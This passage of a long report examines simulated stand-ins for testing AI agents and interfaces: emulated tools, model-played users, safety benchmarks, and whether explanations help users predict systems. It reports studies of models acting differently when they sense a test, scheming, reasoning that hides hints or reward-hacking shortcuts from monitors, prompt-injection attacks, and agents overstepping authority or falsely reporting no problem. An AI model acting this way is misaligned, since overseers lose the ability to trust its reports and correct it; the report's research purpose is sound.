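Neither Zhang nor Liu and colleagues tested a model that had only a specification. The closest evidence comes from older models. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict what would happen next in 31 text games without seeing the games' code. The table gives its accuracy with no rules, with rules written by one of the games' authors, and with rules a model wrote from the code. The first two rows cover only cases in which something changed.

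| | No rules | Author's rules | Model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state of the game | 54.1% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Changes the game makes by itself | 24.4% | 38.6% | 44.1% |
| Score and whether the game is over | 61.5% | 81.8% | 92.1% |

The rules helped most with things the player's action didn't reveal, such as how the game awards points or whether a cup under a running tap fills. But the author knew the finished game and the model had read its code. A designer writing a specification for an unbuilt system would have neither advantage.

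Real documentation may leave out much of what a service does when it rejects a request. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the public documentation of existing services and compared its replies with the real ones. They scored similarity with the same kind of cosine measure Fang and colleagues used for Jamie's repetition, scaled so that identical replies score 100. GPT-4o averaged 63 on requests the real service accepted and 36 on those it rejected.

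They then trained a small model on about 95,000 requests and replies, some of them synthetic. On services it hadn't seen in training, it scored 70 for accepted requests and 94 for rejected ones. It had probably learned how services on that marketplace usually word their error messages. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes similar training on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The recordings have to come from existing systems, so a model can learn from them how similar systems behave but not what a new one should do differently.

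More recent models can also turn the same written description into very different systems. In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate workplaces such as an emergency department from a description of the rules, the available tools and the starting data. Eight AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) completed an average of 67.9 per cent of their tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace, 63.4 per cent when Qwen 3.5 Plus did, and 29.3 per cent when GPT-5.2 did.

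Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is a poor simulator. That may be true, but they had used Gemini to check that the tasks could be solved, which gave it an advantage. Two of their three examples of GPT-5.2's mistakes are also debatable:

- GPT-5.2 refused a return because the 30-day return period had ended. Hu and colleagues say that it invented this rule, but the order details included the 30-day period, and a real shop might well have refused too.
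- GPT-5.2 left a tier 2 specialist out of a staff list. In the log they print, the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, so the omission may have been correct.

If the program existed, running it would settle both questions. Without it, the designer has to decide what should happen and add that to the specification. Someone could test how well a model imitates a service from a specification by giving it a written specification of each of Zhang's 14 services instead of the code, and scoring the replies the same way.

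If a specification is detailed enough to settle most such cases, its designer may not need a model to imitate the whole system. A coding agent could probably turn the rules and stored data into a small program and leave the model only the conversation with the user. The program would record the attempts and decline the $100.01 charge the same way every time, though someone would still have to check that it follows the specification.

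## Safety tests in which models also play the tools and the users

An agent that uses tools can pay the wrong person or delete the wrong files, so teams want to test it before they build it, and before they give it access to real bank accounts. In the typical test, a general-purpose model gets a prompt to act as the product. When it calls a tool, another model invents the reply. A third model sometimes plays the user, and a fourth usually reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. The invented tools have all the faults of simulated services, such as correct replies alongside incorrect records, but safety tests can also mislead in their own ways.

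### ToolEmu

This kind of test began with ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 144 test cases. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), the tools included bank accounts, health records, smart locks and traffic control, and the users' requests were harmless but left out something important.

In an invented example, a user asks the agent to send Alex the money for dinner. The agent looks up Alex in the contacts, and the emulator, the model that plays the tools, writes what the contacts app might return. ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator, which uses notes on what the request leaves out and what could go wrong to set up a situation in which the agent is likely to fail. It might invent two contacts called Alex, in which case the agent fails if it pays one of them without asking which one the user meant.

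A separate evaluator model then looks for unsafe steps. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the opening of the evaluator's prompt, which instructs it to judge strictly from the request, the tool descriptions and the record of the agent's steps, and not to assume that the agent's claims are correct.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) summarise ToolEmu's results in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Even the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, and human reviewers judged 68.8 per cent of the flagged failures to be realistic. If both figures apply to that agent, it failed about 34 of the 144 cases, and about 24 of those failures were realistic.

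Li, Fung and colleagues call the remaining 31.2 per cent a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. If the other 110 runs were all safe, the false positive rate in this example would be about 9 per cent. Neither figure includes failures the evaluator missed.

*AgentGuard* (2025) points out that language models wrote the specifications of ToolEmu's tools and that some of the tools don't exist. For those tools, reviewers could judge only whether a failure sounded plausible. *AgentGuard* also objects that a general model chose which tools to call, whereas a finished product uses its own software and instructions for this and might never make the same calls.

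### What followed

Later designs kept the adversarial emulator or added more roles for models. *SafeAgent* (2025) has one simulator for ordinary conditions and another that reads a list of the task's risks and tries to bring them about. For example, when the agent opens a file called "manuscript.txt", the second simulator has to fill it with something like confidential data.

Most other safety tests use tools that actually run, usually in an isolated environment. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued, only one had a language model emulate the tools. They argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. Their evidence is that a benchmark with real tools reported unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of its risky tasks, compared with 23.9 per cent for ToolEmu. But the benchmarks tested different agents on different tasks, and ToolEmu's figure is for its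 safest agent, so the comparison can't show how much the environment matters.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 for nearly everything except playing the agent. The model expands scenarios that experts wrote, builds the tools, plays a user who pressures the agent, and judges the result. The tools are simulated programs that keep track of their own data, so GPT-5.4 doesn't have to invent each reply. Across 1,072 scenarios and 12 agents, it judged 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe. The rate was below 10 per cent for two Claude models and above 80 per cent for Llama 3.3. These rates don't estimate how often the agents would fail in real use, because few real users push for the unsafe option on every turn.

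Two people labelled each of 160 transcripts. They agreed with each other on 80.0 per cent, and the judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with each person almost as often, 78.1 per cent of the time on average. But some of its verdicts are debatable. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to recommend cheap office headsets that met certain requirements. The simulated user then said that reliability and a professional appearance mattered, and asked for the stronger brand as the main recommendation. DeepSeek complied, and GPT-5.4 labelled this unsafe because the agent had drifted from its original goal, though many buyers would call it good service.

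### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm is a failure that can happen only in the invented environment. If the finished payment app always shows the user the recipient's full name and photo before it sends money, the agent can't silently pay the wrong Alex. The file in *SafeAgent* can also cause a false alarm if the finished agent will never have access to confidential files.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is a false alarm. In one of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, the agent handles building permits. A summary says a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show the fire inspection is still pending. The agent looks at the records, reports that it found no problem, and closes the permit when the user presses it to. Real permit software might refuse to close a permit with a pending inspection, so the closure could be a false alarm. The false report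 is a real failure, because the agent could still make it if the software blocked the closure.

A missed hazard is a danger that arises from the finished system but not from the stand-in. Suppose the bank's server sometimes takes a minute to respond. The agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, so Alex gets paid twice. A test won't reveal this problem if its emulator always replies immediately.

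Several parts of a finished system can create such hazards:

- **Permissions.** Small differences in what an agent can do may matter a great deal. Li, Fung and colleagues cite a test of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Taking away a single tool cut the rate from 59 to 3 per cent. A test with the wrong set of tools could therefore produce a false alarm or miss a hazard.
- **Delays and faulty components.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, list timeouts, services that fail partway and incomplete replies, and propose adding them to tests deliberately. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their own environments can't fully reproduce unreliable tools.
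- **Memory.** When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, the agent's software may replace it with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues report that this has already led real agents to take destructive actions, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it.

Short tests can miss hazards even when the simulated environment is accurate. Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. Over half of the increase came from 35 scenarios about instability in long tasks, where unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28. Those 35 scenarios are a small sample, and many products will have conversations much longer than ten turns.

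### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the agent passes 300 safety trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^300. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95 per cent confidence, the stand-in fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. (This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.) That is still a weak guarantee for a busy product, because an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day with a 1 per cent failure rate would fail at 100 of them.

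The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and each scenario always turned out the same way, it would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would be 9.5 per cent. Even if the trials are independent, an evaluator that catches only 80 per cent of failures raises the bound from 0.99 to 1.24 per cent.

Even a correct bound applies only to the kind of trial the team ran. Li, Fung and colleagues tested 12 models on two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as an email, contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Ten of the models had no failures in 50 trials on the first benchmark, which puts the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate at 7 per cent. On the second benchmark, attacks succeeded against the same ten models between 50 and 100 per cent of the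 time. Attacks always succeeded against three models, which could mean the set-up was faulty, but even the lowest rate of 50 per cent is far above the 7 per cent limit from the first benchmark.

The 300 trials don't bound the finished system's failure rate, because the test didn't include that system's permissions, delays, memory and faults. If the bank's server times out on 2 per cent of payments and the agent always pays again, at least 2 per cent of payments will go wrong. Trials with an emulator that never times out wouldn't reveal these failures, however many the team ran. To bound the rate, the team would need separate evidence about the missing parts, such as measurements of the real payment service.

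### Simulated customers are easier to serve

Agents also depend on what their users tell them. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has a language model play customers who want to change a flight or return a purchase. A program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played the same customers in 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

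The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest one. It did worse than with people when the user was played by any of four models that developers had specially trained to imitate people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

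Judging by the transcripts, most simulated customers were easy to deal with because they were more polite and wrote fuller messages than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people in 15 per cent. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. When the task was to return an air purifier, the person replied in fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o gave everything in full sentences and needed three. People also pushed back. When the agent brought up the wrong flight booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked for help.

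The real gap may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the person had played the role well enough. A company can't screen its customers, and those who ignore instructions are probably harder to serve. On the other hand, the participants were acting, and people with a real refund at stake might be more careful with their order numbers.

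Asking the model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its politeness dropped closer to the human rate, but it also showed less emotion, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can make tasks harder as well as easier. They tested GPT-4o on 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With US participants, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, and 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users.

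This last result is partly to be expected, because they sorted the tasks by the agent's success in only five simulated runs. An agent that can complete a task 20 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance.

The difference in how the conversations failed is more useful for safety. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible for each failure.

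| Source of the failure | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| User | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

A team that tested only with simulated users would probably focus on correcting the agent's own mistakes and spend too little time on what happens when a customer misreads the question or gives the wrong order number. Neither study measured safety directly, but an agent that never receives a wrong order number in testing hasn't shown that it would notice one before cancelling the wrong order.

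Results also depend on which model plays the user and which people it replaces. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, depending on which of four models played the user. With real Americans, it was 50.6 per cent for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4 per cent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users predicted the second group's results less well. The language of the instructions can matter even more. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English.

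### Simulated people are too careful

The safety of many products depends on their users' habits. For example, an assistant that asks for access to a user's email is much less dangerous if people think before agreeing. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such habits, using 30 findings from 15 earlier studies of people.

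One questionnaire asks whether people shred or burn personal documents when they dispose of them. When the prompt described a person's attitudes to the topic in detail, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the most careful answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. When the prompt described the person's attitude to privacy more generally, 461 gave that answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder. In another study, real people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over what would be published, but some of the simulations showed the opposite.

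The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger ones didn't reliably do better. These scores are hard to interpret. On the 11 tests of behaviour, a simulation gets 50 if the simulated people don't react to the original study's change. It gets only about 54 if the change makes them 1.4 times as likely to do something, even if the original study found exactly that. The individual answers are therefore better evidence than the averages.

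Li, Li and colleagues found that models simulating people often applied security rules too widely or behaved ideally, although one prompt produced simulated people who repeatedly said they shared anything online without thinking. The researchers advise caution about using models in place of people in safety tests. If simulated users refuse a risky request for access that many customers would accept, the test misses the hazard.

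### When the model takes the test for a test

A model may also detect that the scenario is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave better than it would in real use because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and every classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This doesn't prove that the models recognise the test prompts as tests, since the two sets of prompts may be about different things. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) measured the probability that models assigned to being in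 a test. It was 15 to 55 per cent even when the prompt said that they were talking to real users.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported evaluation awareness in their own models in 2025 or 2026, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, but they measured it differently, so their figures aren't comparable. The most useful comparison for designers is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which applied the same three measures of awareness to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulations of real use and in traditional hand-written tests. Awareness was at most 2.6 times as common in the simulations as in real use, and much more common in the traditional tests.

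Awareness of being tested can also change what models do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study of tests for covert misbehaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when the researchers removed that reasoning. In such cases the test makes the model look safer than it is. It is much less clear how large the effect would be in an ordinary product test, such as one about paying Alex.

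The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from the environment and awareness that comes from the task. A designer can reduce the first kind by making file names, messages and tool replies more realistic, but the second may be unavoidable. A model given control of a city's traffic lights has good reason to suspect a test, because hardly anyone gives models that job. A team with an unbuilt product also has no record of real use to copy, although it might be able to copy conversations with an earlier product instead.

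### Why the tests are still worth running

These tests are quick and harm nobody. Li, Fung and colleagues estimate that a ToolEmu test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours with a real sandbox. If an agent empties a bank account, the account is only simulated, so a team can repeat the test as often as necessary. It can also try situations that would be too dangerous with real tools or too rare to wait for.

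Most importantly, these tests find failures worth checking. If about two-thirds of the flagged failures are realistic, as in ToolEmu, a designer who reads 30 flagged transcripts will find about 20 real problems. The other ten take a few minutes each to rule out, which is worthwhile because the real problems might otherwise have reached customers.

Failures in these tests can also help designers decide what to build. Jia and colleagues analysed 170 unsafe runs and found that in 79 of them the agent had overstepped its authority or skipped a required confirmation. A designer can respond by putting the confirmation step in ordinary code, where the agent can't skip it.

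Simulated users are useful for the same kind of search. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold. To catch hazards the simulation misses, the team can add failures that someone has thought of, such as timeouts, incomplete replies and a shortened memory. The remaining hazards will appear only when the agent runs on the real components. The team can start connecting these one at a time before any customer uses the product.

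## Whether users can understand and predict the system

A pedestrian who knows what a delivery robot will do next can get out of its way, and a customer who sees that an agent is about to pay the wrong Alex can stop the payment. Designers therefore also use stand-ins to test whether users can understand and predict a system. They can ask users whether they understand it, have them predict its next action, or check whether they notice its mistakes. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

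*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and colleagues, 2025) used all three measures with 271 people. A program recommended restaurants to imaginary groups of five, using one of three rules: the highest total rating, the best score from the least happy member, or the most ratings above 3. Some participants got no explanation, some a sentence, and some a sentence and a bar chart. They rated their own understanding and answered six questions, two on what the program would recommend, two on which change would alter a recommendation, and two on whether a recommendation was correct.

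Neither kind of explanation improved people's answers or their ratings of their own understanding. The choice of rule affected both. A follow-up analysis also suggested that the types of question should be looked at separately, because a combined score hides differences between them.

### A robot that stops for a child

Suppose a company plans a delivery robot for pavements. The specification requires it to stop when somebody might get hurt and to explain why. In the test, a language model receives a description of the scene and writes the robot's lines. The robot stops and says, "I've stopped because a child is near." Test users find this clear and rate the robot as highly understandable.

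The robot the company eventually builds has a sensor and a program that turns the readings into an obstacle score between 0 and 1. The robot stops when the score passes 0.7, and it cannot tell a child from a plastic bag. The table uses invented scores to compare what the robot does with what a user of the stand-in would probably expect.

| Situation | User expects the robot to | Obstacle score | Built robot |
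|---|---|---|---|
| Child in its path | Stop | 0.9 | Stops |
| Plastic bag blowing across its path | Carry on | 0.8 | Stops |
| Child half hidden by a parked car | Stop | 0.5 | Carries on |
| Child standing beside its path | Stop | 0.3 | Carries on |

The user is right one time in four. They would also misjudge the robot's errors. The stop for the bag would look like a fault, although the robot is working as designed. Somebody who thinks the robot recognises children has less reason to step in when it approaches the half-hidden child.

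A language model can write a fluent explanation from the specification and the scene, while the finished robot's explanation has to come from what its sensors and program compute. This gap comes from how the robot is built, and the stand-in may have followed its specification perfectly. Human wizards create the same gap. In the kitchen study, for example, the design students invented confidence scores from their own knowledge.

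The company could add a camera and a second model to the finished robot, so that the robot could truthfully say that a child is near. But if the obstacle score still triggers the stop, the child isn't the reason the robot stops. The robot would give the same explanation if the plastic bag triggered the stop while a child happened to be standing next to it.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

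There is experimental evidence for one step in the argument from the robot example, that people predict a system less well when its explanations don't match what it does. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves. A simulated AI sorted the curves into two classes according to whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, and participants had to predict the class.

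The researchers moved the heat map so that it covered all of the correct stretch or only part of it. It looked equally convincing in every version, and each participant saw only one level of accuracy. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then did 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
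| Participants who could name the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. At 70 per cent, people did little better than guessing, and nobody got more than three-quarters of the answers right. Even with perfect explanations, some participants predicted very well while others were near chance, so the averages are slightly misleading. Some participants who predicted well also described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

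Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their success at prediction only when the explanations were fully correct. This result was exploratory and needs repeating, but it matters for designers who rely on ratings. A stand-in can explain itself exactly as the specification requires, so its users' ratings may be some guide to whether they can predict it. If the finished system's explanations are 70 per cent right, the same questionnaire could be nearly useless. The study used heat maps on curves, though, and people might cope better with a partly wrong sentence from a talking robot.

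### One car shown in three ways

A prototype's appearance can also change what people understand, even when the system behaves identically. Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Context-Based Interface Prototyping*, using an automated car with strips of coloured lights around its front window. The lights signalled to pedestrians what the car had detected and what it was about to do.

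Researchers filmed a real car on a university avenue with a 360-degree camera. The car drove past, picked up somebody else, and stopped for a pedestrian before pulling over for the viewer. A designer rebuilt these scenes as computer graphics. The 42 participants imagined waiting for a shared car with purple lights, while cars for other people had blue ones. For their first viewing, 14 participants watched the 360-degree film in a virtual-reality headset, 14 watched the computer graphics in the same headset, and 14 watched an ordinary video on a monitor. They all filled in questionnaires and gave an interview before seeing the other two versions.

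| | Film in headset | Graphics in headset | Video on monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of being there (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.21 | 2.32 |
| Naturalness of the scene (out of 5) | 4.40 | 3.84 | 3.74 |
| Trust in the car (out of 7) | 4.98 | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| Understood several light patterns | 9 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Mentioned trouble telling blue from purple | 13 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

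The sense of being there and the naturalness of the scene differed significantly between versions, but trust and ratings of the lights, which covered how easy they were to get used to, did not. With 14 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The published means and standard deviations give a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to 1.4 points for the gap in trust between the film and the video. After seeing all three versions, 15 of the 42 participants said they trusted the car more in the real footage, and 11 said their trust hadn't changed.

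The researchers didn't test the last two rows for significance. A chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.06 for understanding the light patterns and about 0.002 for confusing the colours. The evidence for the colour problem is therefore stronger, though it comes from what people happened to mention in interviews. Participants had trouble telling the two colours apart from a distance in the filmed evening light, and the computer graphics made the colours look clearer than they were.

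A designer who used the monitor would have concluded that most people understand the lights, while one who used computer graphics would have concluded that most don't. People in the headsets were distracted by the sky, the trees or an oddly lifelike man standing beside them. The monitor version removed much of this distraction because the researchers had edited the video to keep the car in the centre of the picture. Pedestrians on a real street don't get that help. Hoggenmueller and colleagues recommend ordinary video for focused tests of an interface. That is sensible for finding out which light pattern is confusing, but 12 out of 14 is probably too optimistic as a forecast. They didn't test the lights on people standing in the street, so it isn't clear which version came closest to real conditions.

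The real car resembled the delivery robot in having a "virtual bumper", which detected obstacles in or beside its planned path and slowed the car according to the time left before a collision. One participant thought the computer-generated car had stopped by design and not because it had seen somebody. Another said the real footage showed "a real behaviour of the code of the car". In fact, the researchers had computed the real car's route in advance for the filming, though the bumper and lights used live information.

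The study shows that ratings can stay fairly similar while the number of people who read a display correctly changes a lot. But it involved no language model, and participants didn't have to predict the car's next move or spot a malfunction.

### Predicting an AI and working with one

Even a prediction test can favour the wrong design. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways for an AI to explain its judgement of whether a meal was high in fat. The AI showed either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. It was a script that gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time.

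In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanations and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, an artificial task that researchers use in place of the real one. In the other experiment, people themselves judged the meals, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and explanations.

People predicting the AI preferred explanations that showed similar meals, by 62 per cent to 38, while those making their own decisions preferred lists of ingredients, by 63 per cent to 37. But when the AI was wrong, people making their own decisions were right 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and 48 per cent with lists. They rated their understanding about equally for both. A designer could therefore have chosen either explanation, or seen no difference, depending on the task and what was measured.

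People averaged 64 per cent on the prediction test with both explanations, so the scores didn't help to choose between them. The screen gave the true fat content in this experiment, so anybody who assumed that the AI was always right should have scored higher, at about 75 per cent. A prediction test needs a baseline like this, or a designer may mistake a simple guess for understanding.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because people have to study the AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can skip them when making their own decisions. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the pay and whether the true fat content was visible. A small follow-up offers some support. When 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Designers often ask test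 users to think aloud, which may make those users pay more attention to a stand-in's explanations than customers will.

The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results. The later studies of restaurants and curves fit the general warning about ratings, but they used different tasks and didn't try to reproduce the reversal, so they aren't independent replications.

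### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

If the finished product will be a language model, it could explain its answers by showing users the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Users can trust this explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as a case where the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

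One way to look for a shortcut is to put a hint in the question and see whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). In the other cases, a user reading the explanation would have found a reason for the answer, but not the hint that had changed it.

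Reasoning can also be hard to interpret when it doesn't hide anything. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a solution to a maths problem mattered. They cut the text off just before and just after the step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer, after the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

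In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on the probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a point, and the probability rose from about 0.52 to 0.94, so the step's importance was 0.42. The two sentences look equally important to a reader. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered, did much worse than measurement noise alone would explain. Extra training helped a lot for wrong answers but only a little for correct ones. These were small models doing maths, and Du and colleagues used models as the readers, so people might do better or worse.

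Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and looked for shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

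This small run wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Anyone who judged the first model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor caught a particular cheat 60 per cent of the time when it saw only the model's actions, and 95 per cent of the time when it could also read the reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. A company that tests with one model and ships a later one can't assume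 that the later model's explanations will reveal as much, even if users find them just as clear.

### What a stand-in can still test

The experiments show that people's ratings, predictions and ability to catch errors can diverge, and that inaccurate explanations make prediction harder. They don't compare a prompted stand-in's explanations with those of the system that replaces it. The claim that the stand-in will mislead designers about legibility therefore rests partly on the argument about the delivery robot. The strength of that claim depends on how much the finished system's sources of information will differ from the stand-in's.

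A designer could reply that many useful questions don't depend on why the robot stopped. People can say whether a sentence is too long, whether they noticed a display, and whether they would rather see text or coloured lights. Experiments give this reply some support. The car study revealed the problem with blue and purple before anyone had to put such cars into service. It also led 22 participants to talk about practical situations beyond the lights. Nine expected extra information, for example on their phones, and one worried about not knowing how long the car would wait. The meal and curve experiments used no real AI, yet they showed how people use different kinds of explanation.

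The reply is weaker on how much information users want. People who hear that a child is near may be satisfied with one short sentence, while people whose robot keeps stopping for plastic bags may want to know what it has detected and its confidence level. This is also an argument, but a designer could test it by having the stand-in make those stops. The restaurant study gives another reason for caution, because changing the explanation didn't help people but changing the underlying rule did. A designer could spend weeks improving the robot's sentences when a simpler rule for stopping would help users more.

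The stand-in's explanations become more realistic if, as with the speech transcripts, the model receives only what the finished system will have. Here that is an obstacle score such as 0.8, from which the model could honestly say only that something seems to be in the way. Test users will probably like this explanation less than the sentence about the child, but they will have a better chance of predicting that the system will stop for the plastic bag.

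The designer can then pause the test just before the robot acts and ask users what it will do next. To measure whether users notice errors, the designer could show them 40 short scenes, ten of which contain a mistake the finished robot might make. Users press a button whenever they think the robot is wrong. Someone who catches eight of the ten mistakes and objects to three of the 30 correct actions has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The designer needs both figures, because a user who pressed the button in every scene would catch all ten mistakes.

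## User trust formed on a stand-in

Pressing a button when the robot makes a mistake also measures trust, because a user who trusted the robot completely would never press it. Designers more often use a questionnaire, but the answers may not match what people do.

Stated trust is the trust people report, and reliance is behaviour such as accepting advice or letting a car drive. *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) follows a common definition of trust as an attitude people hold when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An attitude can change while behaviour stays the same. For example, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites an experiment in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's view of it but not how far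 they followed its advice.

Neither a questionnaire nor a record of how much advice users accepted can show by itself whether their trust is calibrated, because calibration also depends on how often the system was right.

### The same trust and four times the errors

Suppose users accept 90 per cent of an assistant's advice, whether or not it is right. The stand-in is right 95 per cent of the time. The company then builds the assistant with a cheaper model that is right 80 per cent of the time, and users still accept 90 per cent of the advice.

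wrong acceptances per 100 answers = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × P(accept, if the answer is wrong)

| Per 100 answers | Stand-in | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 4.5 | 18 |
| Right answers that users reject | 9.5 | 8 |

Users behave the same way with the stand-in and the finished assistant, and might give both the same trust score, but they act on four times as many wrong answers with the finished assistant. The ratio would be the same for more careful users. If they accepted only 30 per cent of wrong answers, they would act on 1.5 with the stand-in and 6 with the finished assistant. To keep the number they act on at the stand-in's 4.5, users would have to accept no more than 22.5 per cent of the finished assistant's wrong answers.

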